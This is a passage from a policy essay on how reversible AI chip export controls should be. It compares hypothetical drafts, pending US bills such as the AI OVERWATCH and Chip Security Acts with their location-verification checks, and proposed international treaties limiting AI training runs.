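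The ministry's lawyers produce two drafts, and both impose the same licence requirement from the first day. Draft A replaces the older rule, because a worldwide licence makes it redundant. It claims jurisdiction over every chip that exceeds the limit and is made with Norlandic technology, wherever the chip is going, and it has no end date. Draft B keeps the older rule and puts the scheme in a separate chapter. It claims jurisdiction only over chips going to countries on the licence list, which at first includes every country. The chapter expires after three years unless parliament renews it. The ministry must justify the limit each year, and sellers may destroy their records two years after the chapter expires.

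In January 2029 a new minister drops the programme. Under Draft A, the minister signs a short order that deletes the worldwide licence requirement. Under Draft B, the minister deletes the chapter. The table shows the position a year later.

| In January 2030 | Under Draft A | Under Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| A Sudrian chip above the limit, sold to a Sudrian university | Inside Norland's jurisdiction, no licence needed | Outside |
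| The same chip, sold to a Westmark company's subsidiary in Sudria | No licence needed, because nobody restored the older rule | Licence needed |
| Ordinary chips that have become fast enough to pass the limit | Newly inside Norland's jurisdiction | Outside |
| Records of sales in 2028 | Sellers must keep them until 2033 | Sellers may destroy them from January 2031 |
| Sudria's blocking law | Still lists the regulation, part of which is in force | Sudria can remove the entry |
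| Bringing the worldwide licence back | One order adding countries | Reissue the whole chapter |

Draft A leaves Norland with too much legal authority over Sudrian universities and too little over its rival. Its authority over the universities also grows automatically, because the jurisdiction clause keeps the 20,000 limit and more chips exceed it each year.

A careful minister could end Draft A just as cleanly, but the lawyers would have to find every consequence of a text that other people wrote two years earlier. For Draft B, the drafters did that work while they still knew what they had changed.

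Draft B does not remove every effect of the control either. The Sudrian distributor may keep refusing large orders out of habit, and its bank may insist on the old contract clauses. A minister who liked the programme could also have had parliament renew it in 2029 without much debate.

Suppose that in March 2030 Norland learns that a company in a third country is buying 50,000 chips for a training run that Norlandic scientists consider dangerous. Under Draft A, the minister can require a licence that afternoon. Under Draft B, the ministry has to reissue the chapter, which could take a day if somebody has kept the text up to date. It would also be reclaiming authority over Sudrian goods in the middle of a crisis, and Sudria might object. Draft A is therefore quicker and causes fewer arguments on the day. Neither draft helps with chips the company has already installed, because licences apply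 to sales and transfers. Norland would need the other country's help with those chips, and may be more likely to get it if it has given up jurisdiction it wasn't using.

### Would anyone fear a control that is easy to end?

The main objection to reversible controls is that companies won't take them seriously. A seller who expects a rule to expire may not invest in obeying it, and a buyer may wait for it to end. The rule may also expire just as the danger arrives.

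Deterrence depends on whether penalties outlast the rule. If a company that sold chips illegally in the last month of a control can still be prosecuted two years later, the end date does not protect it. Cruise lines faced lawsuits under the Helms-Burton Act decades after the relevant rule was suspended, though a safety control hardly needs to go that far. Enforcement probably matters more than the end date. The AI Diffusion Rule had no end date, but companies could discount it as soon as BIS announced that it would not enforce it.

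A more serious problem is that some companies can wait for the control to end. A company that wants to train a model this year can't wait 18 months for chips, because its competitors will have moved on. But a large data centre may need two years of land, power and building work, so a company planning one can start now and order chips for the day after an 18-month control ends. The end date should therefore be further away than the time it takes to build a data centre, or renewal should be so likely that no company would start building on the assumption that the control will lapse. Making renewal that likely sacrifices some of the point of an end date.

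The lapse of the US chemical plant rules supports the worry about bad timing. A bridge extension would have helped there, since a large majority of the House wanted to keep the rules. It would not have saved New START, because the parties had no successor agreement to work towards.

Another reply is to make some duties hard to end but keep their reach narrow. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did this with reactors before most states had joined the NPT. Its inspections covered particular reactors and fuel that one country had sold to another, and they generally lasted as long as the equipment did. Canada, which had built a power reactor in Karachi, ended its nuclear cooperation with Pakistan in 1976, but the IAEA kept inspecting the reactor for decades. It did so even though Pakistan never joined the NPT, and Pakistan built nuclear weapons at other sites.

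Draft B could require anyone who received more than 10,000 chips under a Norlandic licence to admit inspectors until they retired the chips, and no minister could waive this duty alone. The duty would bind only buyers who had accepted it in return for the chips, and it would end when the chips wore out, perhaps six years later. Buyers who waited for the licence requirement to expire would escape the duty, and so would smugglers. But the largest known clusters would stay open to inspection even if the government lost interest in the rest of the programme.

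Whether the affected countries agreed to a duty is a reasonable test of how hard it should be to end. If two rival states agree to limit their training runs, each has to trust that the other won't leave suddenly, so leaving should be slow and visible. That reason doesn't apply to a rule that one state imposes on companies in countries that never agreed to it, so such a rule should be easy to end.

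### The chip bills in the US defence act

In early December 2026 Congress was close to writing several chip controls into law. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported in November that lawmakers were pressing for at least four such bills after the allegations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. An article posted in July by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) said three of them faced significant opposition in the technology industry. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The bills could still fail. Negotiators dropped an earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous defence act after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law.

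The AI OVERWATCH Act, as senators introduced it in April, has hardly any exit terms. It has no end date. Its text lists China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia by name, so only Congress could remove them. It would cancel all existing licences for covered chips on the day it became law, with no time to complete deliveries.

BIS would also have to reject every new application within one business day until two weeks after the Commerce Department delivered the Victory Strategy. The bill sets no deadline for that delivery. Officials could start to change the chip limits only 24 months after that delivery period ended. They would then need a majority vote of an interagency committee, an updated strategy, 30 days' notice to Congress and a finding that the change would not harm national security.

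The limits would also become outdated. BIS would have to refuse licences for any data centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, and for any released after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H200, at 15,824, would remain eligible for a licence, while a chip released in 2028 with a third of its TPP would not. Exporters would have a strong case that the 4,800 limit made no sense, but officials could do nothing about it for at least two years.

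The bill would bring back one idea from the AI Diffusion Rule in a looser form. Trusted American companies could put chips in most countries without a licence if they kept most of their computing power in the United States.

Negotiators have apparently changed the terms since April. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on Bloomberg, reports that the ban on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, including the B200, would last at least 18 months. If the president signs the act in late December, that minimum would end in the summer of 2028. Faisal doesn't report what would happen afterwards. If the ban then ended unless Congress renewed it, the act would have a real expiry date, but if it continued until officials lifted it, the 18 months would only stop them from lifting it sooner.

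The package would also write limits on remote access to chips in overseas data centres into statute, where BIS could not amend them.

Another bill in the package, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Partner countries would have 150 days to align their own controls, so the wind-down period is more for foreign governments than for companies. The deadline would also pressure allies whose cooperation a later safety agreement would need.

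### Location checks in chips

The Chip Security Act, also in the package, covers chips after they leave the United States. One permitted method of checking a chip's location is to have it answer a message from a trusted server nearby. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a Singaporean server. A reply in 5 milliseconds would prove that the chip was closer than Shenzhen.

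The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that works with technology companies, objected to the early version of the Chip Security Act. Its paper *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that compulsory location checks could make American chips less secure. The version introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 would also have required exporters to report chips that turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering.

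The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026, is more flexible. It would let a company use regular on-site audits instead of electronic checks, and it does not direct the Commerce Department to require physical changes to hardware or features such as a remote "kill switch".

Using audits and software checks instead of hardware checks makes the scheme easier to undo. A company can stop an audit the day after repeal and can probably remove a software check with an update, but it can't remove a circuit from a chip in Malaysia. With hardware checks, the manufacturer or the government would still hold the cryptographic keys after repeal, and a later government could switch the checks on again without a new law.

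The amendment has no end date. It requires an assessment of the checks two years after enactment and then every year for three more years. Each assessment would cover possible improvements to the checks, but would not have to cover whether they were still needed. The Commerce Department could waive the requirements only if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with uncontrolled foreign chips. An end to smuggling would not by itself be grounds for a waiver. The department would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a quantitative analysis.

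The Commerce Department could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, including chips in allied countries. The amendment sets no date for deleting this record. A drafter who wanted the scheme to be reversible could add a deletion date in one sentence.

Repealing the act might not end the tracking either. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. Nvidia can do this by contract, whether or not Congress passes a law.

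### Draft agreements to limit AI training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement in 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations. Many companies have already used more than that to train a single model. Inspectors would track AI chips to check compliance, and a technical body could revise the limits as methods improved.

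The draft agreement has no end date. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events, as under the NPT, but would have to give twelve months' notice instead of three. During those months it would have to help inspectors establish that it would be unable to build dangerous AI after it left, so leaving would not free it from the agreement's main restriction. That is severe, but a short notice period would offer little protection, because a state could leave and then finish a dangerous model within months.

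*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, who are linked to the campaign group ControlAI, aims instead to prevent the development of superintelligence for twenty years. A fixed period gives governments a deadline for finding a safe way forward. It also gives a state that wants to be the first to develop superintelligence a date to prepare for, just as the company builds its data centre while it waits for the chips.

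Neither plan would work with two states alone, since chips and researchers can move to other countries. The Institute's draft would have members keep chips away from countries outside the coalition, which would not have consented. The members' duties to each other could be slow to end, as in the draft. For outside countries, the members could agree that the chip restrictions would stop as soon as a country joined, and that each member would repeal its own rules if the coalition broke up.
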